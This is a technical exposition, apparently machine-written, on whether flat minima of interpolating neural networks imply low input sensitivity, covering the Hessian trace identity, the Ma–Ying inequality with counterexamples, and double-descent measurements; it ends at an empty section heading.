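# Sharp minima and input sensitivity in neural networks that fit their training data exactly

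## Exact fits, sharp minima and sensitive functions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a fixed set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the weights a small distance that way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

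Large networks often have more weights than training examples, and training can then bring the loss down to zero. A setting of the weights that fits every training example exactly is an *interpolating solution*. Such solutions are easy to reach, even when the labels are random. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and kept the training settings the same. The networks still reached zero training loss. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) compares training on true labels with training on random ones. Training error is low in both cases, but test error, the error on examples kept out of training, is low only with the true labels.

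A perfect fit to the training data doesn't determine how a network behaves on other inputs. One old proposal is to look at the loss around the final weights. If a tiny change to the weights ruins the fit, a tiny change to the input may also ruin the output.

### Many functions through the same points

Take five training inputs on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and give each the label 0. The constant function $f(x)=0$ fits them exactly. So does $\sin(20\pi x)$, which is zero at every whole number and completes ten full waves between each pair of neighbours. So does a function that is zero everywhere except for one triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.02, halfway between two of the points. The squared-error training loss for $n$ examples is

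$$L = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of input $x_i$. Only the five values at the five training inputs enter this formula, so all three functions have a loss of exactly zero. Minimizing harder will not separate them. Whatever selects one of them has to come from elsewhere: the form of the network, the starting weights, the way the training method moves.

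Neural networks that fit noisy data exactly can have spikes in the functions they compute. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies networks with one input and one hidden layer, whose functions are made of straight pieces. One exact fit joins each training point to the next with a straight line. The exact fit with the smallest weights instead uses fewer pieces and overshoots the data, which creates spikes above and below them. The spikes are worst where two training inputs are very close together but noise has given them different labels. As the number of noisy examples grows, the spikes make the average squared error grow without limit, but the average absolute error stays within a constant factor of the best possible.

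Spikes can also be harmless on average. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) built predictors by adding a very narrow spike at each noisy training point to a smooth function that follows the signal. These predictors fit the noise exactly, yet their predictions approach the best possible ones as data accumulate, because the spikes take up so little of the input space. Haas and colleagues also proved, for a broad class of kernel methods (which approximate very wide networks) and a fixed number of input dimensions, that a predictor that overfits noisy labels can approach the best possible accuracy only if it has large derivatives.

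Ordinary training usually avoids exact fits that generalize poorly, but it can reach them. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) reports that SGD reaches exact fits with poor test accuracy when it starts from specially prepared weights. Preparing those weights requires the training inputs but not their labels. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) gives a less extreme example, with networks trained on all 60,000 images of the handwritten-digit set MNIST, on 10% of them and on 1%. All three networks are at viable minima of the loss on the 1% sample, but the networks trained on more data have higher test accuracy.

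### Sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs

Write the network's output as $f(x,W)$, with input $x$ and weights $W$. One can disturb either argument, and the two disturbances have separate vocabularies.

Sharpness in the weights is measured using the *Hessian* $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. At an interpolating solution the loss and its gradient are both zero, so a small shift $u$ of the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 u^\top H u$. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The most that a shift of length $r$ can raise the loss is about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}r^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the *largest eigenvalue*. A shift of length $r$ in a random direction raises the loss by about $r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2p$ on average, where $p$ is the number of weights and the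 *trace* $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Sharpness* means either $\lambda_{\max}$ or $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ unless the text names another measure, and a *flat minimum* is one with low sharpness.

The *input gradient* $\nabla_x f$ measures local sensitivity to the input. It is the derivative of the output with respect to the input, taken at one input. The *Lipschitz constant* is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in a region. For a smooth function on a convex region, it equals the largest length of the input gradient there. *Brittleness* means that the learned function changes a lot when its input changes a little. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it.

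The local and regional measures can differ greatly. In the five-point example, the constant function and the function with one triangular spike both have an input gradient of zero at every training point, but their Lipschitz constants are 0 and 100, respectively.

Weight sensitivity can also be low when input sensitivity is high, and vice versa, even in a model with one weight. Let $f(x,w)=wx$, with a single training example whose label is 1. If the training input is $x=0.01$, the exact fit is $w=100$. The Hessian is $x^2=0.0001$, so the minimum is extremely flat, but the input gradient is $w=100$, so the function is steep. If the training input is instead $x=100$, the exact fit is $w=0.01$. The Hessian is then 10,000 and the input gradient is 0.01, so the minimum is sharp but the function changes slowly. Any theorem that derives smoothness from flatness must therefore account for the size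 of the weights and the inputs.

### The trace identity

For squared error there is an exact formula for the trace at an interpolating solution, and most of the theory starts from it. Take a network with a single output and differentiate $L$ once with respect to the weights:

$$\nabla_W L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i,W)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_W f(x_i,W).$$

Differentiate again, using the product rule:

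$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_W f(x_i,W)\,\nabla_W f(x_i,W)^\top+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i,W)-y_i\big)\,\nabla^2_W f(x_i,W).$$

*Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) writes out the same split. The usual name for the first sum is the Gauss-Newton part. The second carries the error on each example as a factor, and at an exact fit every one of those errors is zero, so the whole sum vanishes. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) warns against dropping it as a matter of routine, but confirms that it disappears at an interpolating minimum. What remains is a sum of matrices of the form $vv^\top$, and the trace of $vv^\top$ is the squared length of $v$. Hence, at an interpolating solution $W^*$,

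$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_W f(x_i,W^*)\big\|^2 .$$

The trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Ma and Ying (2021) state the identity in this form in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. They call the trace "flatness", so a large flatness means a sharp minimum. Without the factor $\tfrac12$ in the loss, the trace would be twice as large, which matters when comparing numbers between papers.

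The remaining sum has only $n$ terms, and each curves the loss in a single direction. At most $n$ eigenvalues are therefore nonzero, and $\lambda_{\max}\le\mathrm{tr}(H)\le n\lambda_{\max}$. At an exact fit, a network with a million weights and a thousand examples has at least 999,000 independent directions in which the loss does not curve.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead, a loss that penalizes a low predicted probability for the correct class. The identity fails for this loss, which approaches zero without reaching it as the predicted probabilities approach certainty. Its curvature shrinks at the same time, so a classifier can look flatter simply because it has become more confident. With $\hat y$ for the vector of predicted probabilities, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's class scores is $\mathrm{diag}(\hat y)-\hat y\hat y^\top$, which shrinks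 to zero as $\hat y$ puts all its weight on one class. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) uses this to prove that the largest Hessian eigenvalue goes to zero as the network approaches an exact fit.

### Where the idea came from

*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) argued for flat minima on the grounds that they take fewer bits to describe. The weights at a sharp minimum must be specified with high precision because a small rounding error spoils the fit, while many of the weights at a flat minimum can be rounded coarsely. According to the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor, a model with a shorter description should predict better on new data.

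They made this concrete with a box around the weights. Each weight $w_{ij}$ has a tolerance $\Delta w_{ij}$, which is how far it can move, together with all the others, before the error exceeds a chosen limit. The bit count is then, up to a constant, $-\sum\log\Delta w_{ij}$, and their algorithm minimizes the training error plus a multiple of that count. *Flat Minima*, the longer treatment by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), requires both low error inside the region and that all the weight settings there compute almost the same function. In practice the algorithm penalizes an expression built from the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, which also appear in the trace identity.

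Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's clearest test was a small classification task with 200 noisy training points, on which no method can get below 9.27% error. Ten networks with ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten with the same starting weights and the flatness penalty ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The penalty also switched off all but one of the hidden units. This is a good result, but it is little help in choosing between exact fits, because the penalized networks did better by not fitting the noise. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber report that the ordinary networks kept changing their weights to learn the outliers, while the penalized ones had essentially stopped.

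*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea back to prominence. Practitioners wanted large batches because many processors can share the work, but networks trained that way tended to do worse on test data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training data. They used Adam, a variant of SGD, started each configuration from five random points, and continued until the loss stopped improving.

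Hessian eigenvalues took too much computation to find, so they measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights for the highest loss. Each weight could move by up to 0.001 times the sum of its absolute value and one. They recorded the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the loss at the final weights.

| Data and network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
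|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| TIMIT speech, fully connected | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

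Training accuracy was above 98% throughout. In all six cases the large-batch solution is sharper and less accurate on test data, but a larger increase in sharpness does not always come with a larger loss of accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rises more than 160-fold and test accuracy falls by 0.2 points, while on the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rises about ninefold and test accuracy falls by 3 points. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, this does not refute a link between sharpness and test accuracy, but it does mean that one could not predict the accuracy loss from the sharpness.

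Keskar and colleagues proposed that small batches make the training steps noisy, and that this noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys until they settle in a wide one. A warm-start experiment supports this explanation. They trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the data), saved the weights after each epoch, and continued from each saved point with large batches. Large-batch runs that started from early epochs ended at sharp, less accurate solutions, while those that started after enough small-batch epochs ended at flatter, more accurate ones.

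Another of their experiments fits the story less well. With randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored training images, the large-batch version of the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% accuracy against 89.82% for small batches, and the deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.88% against 63.05%. Accuracy had recovered, but sharpness had fallen by only a third to a half and was still 469 and 271, far above the small-batch values in the table. Keskar and colleagues read the remaining sharpness as "suggesting sensitivity to images contained in neither training or testing set". They inferred this sensitivity to inputs from sharpness in the weights, without measuring any response to a changed image.

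The link between batch size and accuracy also weakened. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) studied the same gap. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later experiments that traced the gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training and removed it by adjusting that number. Other experiments in the survey used batches of up to 8,192 images on the large ImageNet collection with no loss of accuracy, but such a batch is less than 1% of ImageNet, a much smaller share than the 10% that Keskar and colleagues used.

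The general claim remained common after these corrections. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) describe "flat interpolators generalize well" as a common heuristic but call it vacuous as stated, because rescaling the layers changes sharpness without changing the function. They show that a narrower version holds for the flattest interpolating solutions of two-layer networks, under assumptions on the data.

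### The claimed chain

Ma and Ying put together the full argument from training to robustness. They start from the claim that training limits sharpness, because gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size, and the noise of SGD adds further limits.

Low sharpness limits input sensitivity. By the trace identity, a small trace means small weight gradients on average over the training examples. The first layer multiplies the input by weights, which ties each weight gradient to the input gradient at the same example. The input gradients at the training points must therefore be small as well, provided the first-layer weights are not too large and the inputs not too small. This is only an upper bound on input sensitivity, so a sharp minimum can still compute a very smooth function, as $w=0.01$ does in the one-weight example. The popular converse, that sharp minima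 make brittle functions, needs separate evidence.

Low input sensitivity should give a network robustness and accuracy on new data. Suppose the sign of a single output decides the class, the output at some input is $m$, and the Lipschitz constant around that input is $K$. Then no change to the input smaller than $|m|/K$ can flip the class. Similarly, if a new input lies within a distance $\delta$ of a training input, the network's output there is within $K\delta$ of the training label. This helps accuracy only if $\delta$ is small and the true answer also varies slowly, so Ma and Ying assume that nearly all new inputs fall close to some training example.

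## The inequality that links weight sensitivity to input sensitivity

Ma and Ying use the first layer to get from sharpness to input gradients. This layer multiplies its weights by the input before any other operation, so a small change to either reaches the rest of the network as a small change in their product.

### One factor in both gradients

Collect the first-layer weights in a matrix $W_1$, with one row per neuron, and all the other weights in $W_2$. The input $x$ affects the output only through the product $z=W_1x$, so the network has the form $f(x,W)=\tilde f(W_1x,W_2)$. Let $g=\partial\tilde f/\partial z$ be the vector of sensitivities of the output to the entries of $z$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards from the output, produces $g$ when it reaches the first layer. The chain rule then gives

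$$\nabla_{W_1}f=g\,x^\top,\qquad \nabla_x f=W_1^\top g .$$

The squared entries of $g\,x^\top$ add up to $\|g\|^2\|x\|^2$, so the weight gradient has length exactly $\|g\|\,\|x\|$. The input gradient has length at most $\|W_1\|\,\|g\|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Eliminating $\|g\|$ gives, for every input other than zero,

$$\|\nabla_x f\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\| .$$

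Now square both sides and average over the $n$ training inputs. Replacing every $\|x_i\|$ on the right with the smallest one can only make the right-hand side larger. So can replacing the gradient for the first layer with the gradient for all the weights. At an interpolating solution $W^*$, the trace identity turns the average squared length of that full gradient into $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, and the result is

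$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x f(x_i,W^*)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\|W_1^*\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\;\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The left side of the inequality is the average squared input gradient at the training points. The right side is the sharpness multiplied by a factor that depends on the first-layer weights and the smallest training input.

Ma and Ying prove this for squared error and a single output. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, repeat the derivation for several outputs. They also show that a skip connection around the first layer, which passes the input on unchanged alongside the layer's output, adds a term that the weight gradient doesn't bound.

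Both papers treat convolutional networks as covered by the inequality, but the derivation treats every entry of $W_1$ as a separate weight. A convolutional layer reuses one small filter at every position of an image, so the gradient for the filter is a sum over positions, and its terms can cancel. For example, let $f=a_1wx_1+a_2wx_2$, where the filter is the single weight $w$. Let $a_1=1$, $a_2=-1$ and $w=\tfrac12$, with one training input $(1,1)$ whose label is 0. The network fits this input exactly, and the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero. The squared input gradient is 0.5, but the right-hand side of the inequality is only 0.0625, so the inequality fails. A theorem for convolutional networks would need an extra condition that rules out such cancellation.

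### One neuron without a bias

The simplest case shows how much the factor in front of the trace matters. Let $f(x)=a\cdot\mathrm{relu}(wx)$, where $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ equals $z$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise, and let the only training example be $x=1$ with label 1. An exact fit with positive weights requires $aw=1$, so the slope is 1 for every positive input. At $x=1$, the derivatives of the output with respect to $a$ and $w$ are $w$ and $a$, so the trace is $a^2+w^2$.

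| $a$ | $w$ | Squared slope | Trace of the Hessian | Upper bound on the squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 1.0001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 100.01 | 10,001 |

All three rows describe the same function. The last two have the same sharpness, but the bound is almost exact in one and ten thousand times too large in the other. The best bound in the table is at a sharp minimum, so a good bound doesn't require a low trace.

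Since $aw=1$, the bound equals $w^2(a^2+w^2)=1+w^4$. The 1 comes from the derivative with respect to the first-layer weight and equals the squared slope. The slack is the $w^4$ term, which comes from the derivative with respect to $a$ and appears only because the trace counts every weight in the network.

### One neuron with a bias

Most networks also give each neuron a bias, an extra weight that shifts the point at which the neuron switches on. Let $f(x)=a\cdot\mathrm{relu}(wx-b)$, with the same training example. An exact fit now needs $a(w-b)=1$, which leaves room to choose the slope freely. Pick any slope $s>0$ and any $a>0$, and set

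$$w=\frac{s}{a},\qquad b=\frac{s-1}{a}.$$

Then $a(w-b)=1$, so the fit is exact, and the slope at the training point is $aw=s$. The derivatives of the output with respect to $a$, $w$ and $b$ are $1/a$, $a$ and $-a$. The trace is therefore

$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\frac1{a^2}+2a^2 ,$$

and $s$ has dropped out. The smallest possible trace is $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$, at $a\approx0.84$, and it is available at every slope. With $s=1000$, the function is zero up to $x=0.999$, climbs to 1 at $x=1$ and reaches 11 at $x=1.01$. The minimum is exactly as flat as it is with $s=1$.

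The inequality still holds. At the smallest trace, its right-hand side is $4s^2$. When $s=1000$, this is four million, while the true squared slope is one million. But the bound is large only because $w$ has grown to about 1,189. Without the weights, the trace gives no information about the slope.

Measuring sharpness over a larger region wouldn't help either. At this training point the loss depends on $w$ and $b$ only through their difference. Raising both by the same amount moves the weights along a line of exact fits, and the loss has the same shape around every point on that line. The highest loss within a fixed distance is therefore the same for the steep function as for the gentle one.

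The problem also occurs with many training points. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, give each training example its own neuron, which is active at that example and inactive at all the others. This is possible whenever every training input is a corner of the smallest convex region that contains them all. The first-layer weights and biases are proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and with labels of $\pm1$ the function has slope $1/\varepsilon$ at every training point. Moving a training input a distance $\varepsilon$ in the right direction turns its neuron off and changes the output from $\pm1$ to zero.

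Wen and colleagues prove that no exact fit has a lower trace than this one. The gradient at each example has a squared length of at least $2|y_i|\sqrt{\|x_i\|^2+1}$, and their construction reaches this minimum at all the examples together, however small $\varepsilon$ is. For a single example at $x=1$ with label 1, the expression gives the same $2\sqrt2$ as above. (They leave the factor $\tfrac12$ out of the loss, so the traces in their paper are twice as large.)

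They also apply this to inputs whose $d$ coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$, with the product of the first two coordinates as the label. One of the flattest exact fits outputs zero on every input outside the training set, while another, with the same data and architecture, is correct on every input. Without first-layer biases, all the flattest exact fits have a test error of order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors, once the number of training examples $n$ is large enough.

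The construction relies on the ReLU being zero for negative inputs, which lets a neuron contribute nothing at most training points. Vardhan and colleagues consider two-layer networks whose activation functions have no such zero region. Under their assumptions on the data, a bias adds to the sharpness, and it is zero at the flattest minima. Using the bias this way therefore depends on having ReLU or a similar activation, though those are very common.

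Both examples show which functions a flat minimum can compute, but leave open whether training finds them. Ma and Ying argue that training normally won't produce a large first layer next to a small second one. In a ReLU network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers constant, so one layer can't grow alone. For the neuron with a bias, the constant quantity is $a^2-w^2-b^2$. If training starts with this quantity at zero, an exact fit with slope $s$ has $a^4=s^2+(s-1)^2$, and the trace is 3 at $s=1$ but about 281 at $s=100$. The steeper fit is now sharper, but only because of the balance between the layers, which the Hessian doesn't measure.

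### What the bound leaves open

Even with moderate first-layer weights, the inequality bounds only the average squared input gradient over the training examples. With a bound of 10 over 1,000 examples, one example can still have a squared gradient near 10,000 if the others are close to zero, and one such example is enough for an adversarial input.

A single small training input can also make the bound much looser for the whole training set. Suppose 999 images have length 10 and one nearly black image has length 0.1. The factor $1/\min_i\|x_i\|^2$ is then 100, whereas it would be 0.01 without the dark image. Chen and colleagues replace this factor with the average of $1/\|x_i\|^2$, which is about 0.11 in this case, but they bound the average length of the input gradient, which is weaker than bounding its average squared length.

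Training never brings the loss to exactly zero, so the trace identity is only approximate in practice. Chen and colleagues show that if the network misses each label by less than $\varepsilon$ and the second derivatives of the output with respect to each weight stay below $M$, the trace differs from the average squared weight gradient by less than $pM\varepsilon$, where $p$ is the number of weights. They treat this difference as small, but with a million weights, $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound allows an error of up to 10,000. The actual error may be far smaller, but one would have to measure it.

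Because the inequality gives only an upper bound, a sharp minimum can also compute a function with low input sensitivity, as the neuron with slope 1 and a trace of 100.01 does.

### From training points to their neighbourhoods

A small gradient at one point is compatible with a cliff right next to it, so robustness needs a bound that holds in a region. Ma and Ying get one by using the product $W_1x$ a second time. Let $x_*$ be a training input and $x$ a nearby input. Instead of moving the input from $x_*$ to $x$, one can keep it at $x_*$ and add

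$$V=\frac{W_1^*(x-x_*)\,x_*^\top}{\|x_*\|^2}$$

to the first-layer weights. Since $Vx_*=W_1^*(x-x_*)$, the first layer passes on exactly the same values in both cases, and the rest of the network can't distinguish them. The change to the weights has length at most $\|W_1^*\|\,\|x-x_*\|/\|x_*\|$. Every small step in input space therefore corresponds to a small step in weight space, at the same training input.

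This helps if the weight gradient stays under control near the minimum. Ma and Ying assume that, for all weight settings $W'$ within a distance $r$ of $W^*$,

$$\|\nabla_Wf(x_*,W')\|\le C\big(\|\nabla_Wf(x_*,W^*)\|+1\big)$$

for some constant $C$. The gradient may jump, as it does when a ReLU neuron switches on, but it may not become very large. For every input within $r\|x_*\|/\|W_1^*\|$ of the training input, it follows that

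$$\|\nabla_xf(x,W^*)\|\le\frac{C\,\|W_1^*\|}{\|x_*\|}\big(\|\nabla_Wf(x_*,W^*)\|+1\big).$$

Larger first-layer weights now both raise the bound on the gradient and shrink the region in which the bound applies. For the neuron with a bias, $w=s/a$, so this region shrinks in proportion to $1/s$ as the slope $s$ grows.

To bound the error on new data, Ma and Ying add assumptions about the data. A new input must lie within a distance $\delta$ of some training input with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The learned function and the true one must both stay below a constant $M$ in size, and the true function must have a bounded slope. The expected squared error on new data is then, up to constant factors, at most

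$$n^{1/k}\,\delta^2+\varepsilon M^2 .$$

The constants depend on the first-layer norm, the smallest input, the step size and the batch size. The number $k$ is the order of the gradient average that training controls. When $k=1$, this average is the average squared gradient, which equals the trace. Larger $k$ requires stronger conditions on the noise of SGD.

With $k=1$ the first term is $n\delta^2$. The factor $n$ appears because one example's squared gradient can be as large as $n$ times the average over $n$ examples. If the inputs fill a region of $D$ dimensions, the gaps between $n$ training points are about $n^{-1/D}$, so $n\delta^2$ shrinks with more data only if $D$ is below 2. Flatness alone therefore gives a bound that improves with more data only when the inputs lie along something like a curve. For general $k$ the same calculation allows any $D$ below $2k$. Ma and Ying state a more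 cautious condition, $D$ below $k$, and argue that real data often lie near surfaces of low dimension.

Covering the data takes many examples even on such surfaces. Halving $\delta$ multiplies the number needed by about $2^D$, or about a million for $D=20$. Chen and colleagues object to the theorem for this reason. In their experiments, sharpness correlated more strongly with input sensitivity than with the gap between training and test performance, and lower sharpness didn't always bring better test accuracy.

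The bound on adversarial robustness requires fewer assumptions, and none about coverage, because it applies only around the training examples. If the weight gradients are bounded near the minimum, then an input within $\delta$ of a training point changes the output by at most a constant times $\delta$, as long as $\delta$ stays inside the region described above. The bound contains the same $n^{1/(2k)}$ as the square root of the first term in the test-error bound, along with the square root of the number of input dimensions, so for images the guaranteed radius could be tiny.

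*On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey, 2023) takes a different approach to the gap between the training points and the rest of the input space. It assumes a direct tie between the Hessian and the input gradients at the training points, based on earlier measurements of Hessian eigenvalues, and then proves how closely those gradients approximate the Lipschitz constant over the whole data distribution. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) extends the argument from slopes to curvature, which is how quickly the input gradient changes from one input to the next. High curvature makes attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, unreliable. The paper builds on existing bounds between weight space and input space to argue that the small weight gradients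 favoured by SGD also limit this curvature.

### Do the two gradients move together in practice?

Ma and Ying tested the link on trained networks. For each network, they computed the root-mean-square length of the weight gradient and of the input gradient over the training points. At an exact fit, the root-mean-square length of the weight gradient is the square root of the trace.

One network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 500 neurons. It was trained on five of the ten classes of FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, with 1,000 images per class. The other was a convolutional network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, also with 1,000 images each. The paper calls it VGG-11, after a standard image classifier, but the appendix describes a smaller network with five convolutional layers. One series of runs varied the step size with the batch size fixed at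 20, and another varied the batch size with the step size fixed at 0.1. Each combination had five runs of 100,000 steps.

The two gradients rose and fell together in both networks. Both were smallest with large steps and small batches. A 14-layer residual network, trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 with 500 images each, showed the same pattern. Ma and Ying present these results as scatter plots and describe the correlations as strong, without giving coefficients.

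The first-layer norm of the fully connected network was 1.03 at the start of training, 1.22 after 1,000 steps, 2.01 after 10,000 and 2.27 after 50,000, with almost no change over the last 30,000 steps. This supports the paper's claim that the norm stays moderate. Still, the inequality contains the square of the norm, so the factor in front of the trace grew nearly fivefold during training.

These experiments are small, measure both gradients only at the training points, and include no adversarial inputs. The two gradients also share the factor $g$, so some correlation across runs is unsurprising if the first layers are similar in size. The experiments do show that nothing like the steep neuron with a bias dominated in these networks.

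Chen and colleagues repeated the test with more measurements. They trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and batch sizes of 8, 20 and 32, averaging over five random starts. Once the training loss was close to zero, sharpness and input sensitivity fell together. They then trained 100 models for each of several combinations of network and dataset. Input sensitivity correlated positively with sharpness in all of these experiments, but in some it correlated negatively with the right-hand side of their version of the inequality. Only the factor containing the first-layer weights and the input lengths can cause this reversal. They concluded that the inequality doesn't by itself explain the correlation, and proposed a version that sums the contributions of all layers.

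Weight size matters even more when the networks differ in design. Chen and colleagues compared 181 pretrained vision transformers, which classify images by processing each one as a sequence of patches. Sharpness correlated with input sensitivity only after they scaled sharpness by the size of the weights and sensitivity by the size of the inputs. Even then, a few families of models fell well outside the trend.

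## Sharpness and input sensitivity across model sizes and noisy labels

Ma and Ying compared networks of the same size under different training settings, as did Chen and colleagues in most of their experiments. Changing the size is a harder test of the link between sharpness and input sensitivity. Every extra weight adds a term to the trace of the Hessian, so one might expect larger networks to be sharper and more sensitive to their inputs.

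### Double descent

As a neural network grows, its test error often falls, rises until the *interpolation threshold*, and then falls again. The threshold is the smallest model size at which the network fits all its training data. This curve is called *double descent*, and noisy labels make its peak higher. Classical statistics predicts only the first fall and the rise, because a small model misses the pattern and a large one also fits the noise.

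A linear model shows why the peak is at the threshold. Let $f(x)=w\cdot x$ have $p$ weights and $n=100$ training examples whose input entries are independent standard normals. The labels are pure noise with variance 1, so the best possible prediction is always 0. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the shortest $w$ that minimizes the training loss. Its expected squared length is $p/(n-p-1)$ when $p<n-1$ and $n/(p-n-1)$ when $p>n+1$. The input gradient is $w$, so this is also the expected squared input gradient, and it equals the extra test error from fitting the noise. The Hessian is the average of $x_ix_i^\top$, with an expected trace of $p$.

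| Weights $p$ | Squared input gradient, and extra test error | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 | 102 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 110 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 1,000 |

A network with about as many weights as training examples has almost no choice of exact fit, and the one available needs large weights. Adding many more weights allows many exact fits, and gradient descent finds one with small weights.

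In a linear model, the trace of the Hessian keeps rising through the threshold without peaking, because the Hessian depends only on the inputs. Input sensitivity can therefore peak without sharpness peaking. In a deep network, the Hessian also depends on the weights, so its trace could peak too, but we would have to measure it to know.

### Measurements at the threshold

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, measured sharpness and input sensitivity in two families of networks, with widths from 1 to 64. The first were five-layer convolutional networks with 510 to about 1.56 million weights, and the second were ResNets, 18-layer networks with skip connections, with 2,902 to about 11.2 million weights. They trained both families on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomized, and also trained the convolutional networks on CIFAR-100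 without added noise. They used cross-entropy loss and SGD with a fixed step size, and left out weight decay and batch normalization, which might have smoothed the learned functions on their own. On the noisy CIFAR-10 data, the interpolation threshold was at width 14 for the convolutional networks and width 5 for the ResNets.

The main measure is the root-mean-square size of the input gradient over the training images. With several outputs, the input gradient is a matrix, and its size is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small input change. This average rose with width up to the interpolation threshold and then fell, closely following the test error. Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

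The average input gradient is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For an upper bound, Gamba and colleagues multiplied the spectral norms of all the layers, which works because a ReLU never increases the difference between two values. This product also peaked near the threshold in the convolutional networks and the ResNets. The true constant lies between the two bounds, but it need not have peaked. If the bounds fell from 10 and 10,000 to 5 and 5,000, for example, the true constant could still have risen from 20 to 2,000.

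The Hessian is too large to write down for these networks, so Gamba and colleagues estimated its trace by averaging $v^\top Hv$ over 100 random vectors $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$. Unlike in the linear model, the trace peaked near the threshold and then fell, even though the number of weights kept growing. The largest eigenvalue followed the same pattern. Among the networks wide enough to fit the training data, those with larger input gradients also had larger traces and higher test errors.

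Cross-entropy complicates the result for the trace, because the curvature of this loss shrinks as a network becomes more confident. Gamba and colleagues found that confidence on the training data rose steadily with width, without peaking, and concluded that it couldn't have produced the double-descent pattern. But this rise may still explain part of the fall in the trace beyond the threshold. The fall in the input gradient is stronger evidence, because they measured the gradient on the class scores before converting them to probabilities. Greater confidence requires larger scores, which would tend to increase this gradient.

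They also followed the input gradient during training. It starts near zero, because the initial weights are small, and grows as a network fits the data. In networks well below the threshold, it soon levels off with part of the data still unfitted. Networks near the threshold need long training to fit all the data, and their input gradients keep growing throughout. The widest networks fit the data quickly, and their input gradients then grow slowly. The distance between the initial and final weights, relative to the size of the initial weights, also peaked near the threshold in almost all layers. A plausible explanation is that a wide network has to change less to fit the same labels, but the experiments don't separate this from other effects of width.

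Input gradients peaked at the same width on test images and random noise as on the training images, and the values on noise were close to those on the training images.

Gamba and colleagues also trained eight-layer transformers to translate from German to English and from English to French. They measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which also peaked near the interpolation threshold. This extends the input sensitivity result to language, but not the sharpness result, because they report no Hessian measurements for these models.

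### What the inequality explains

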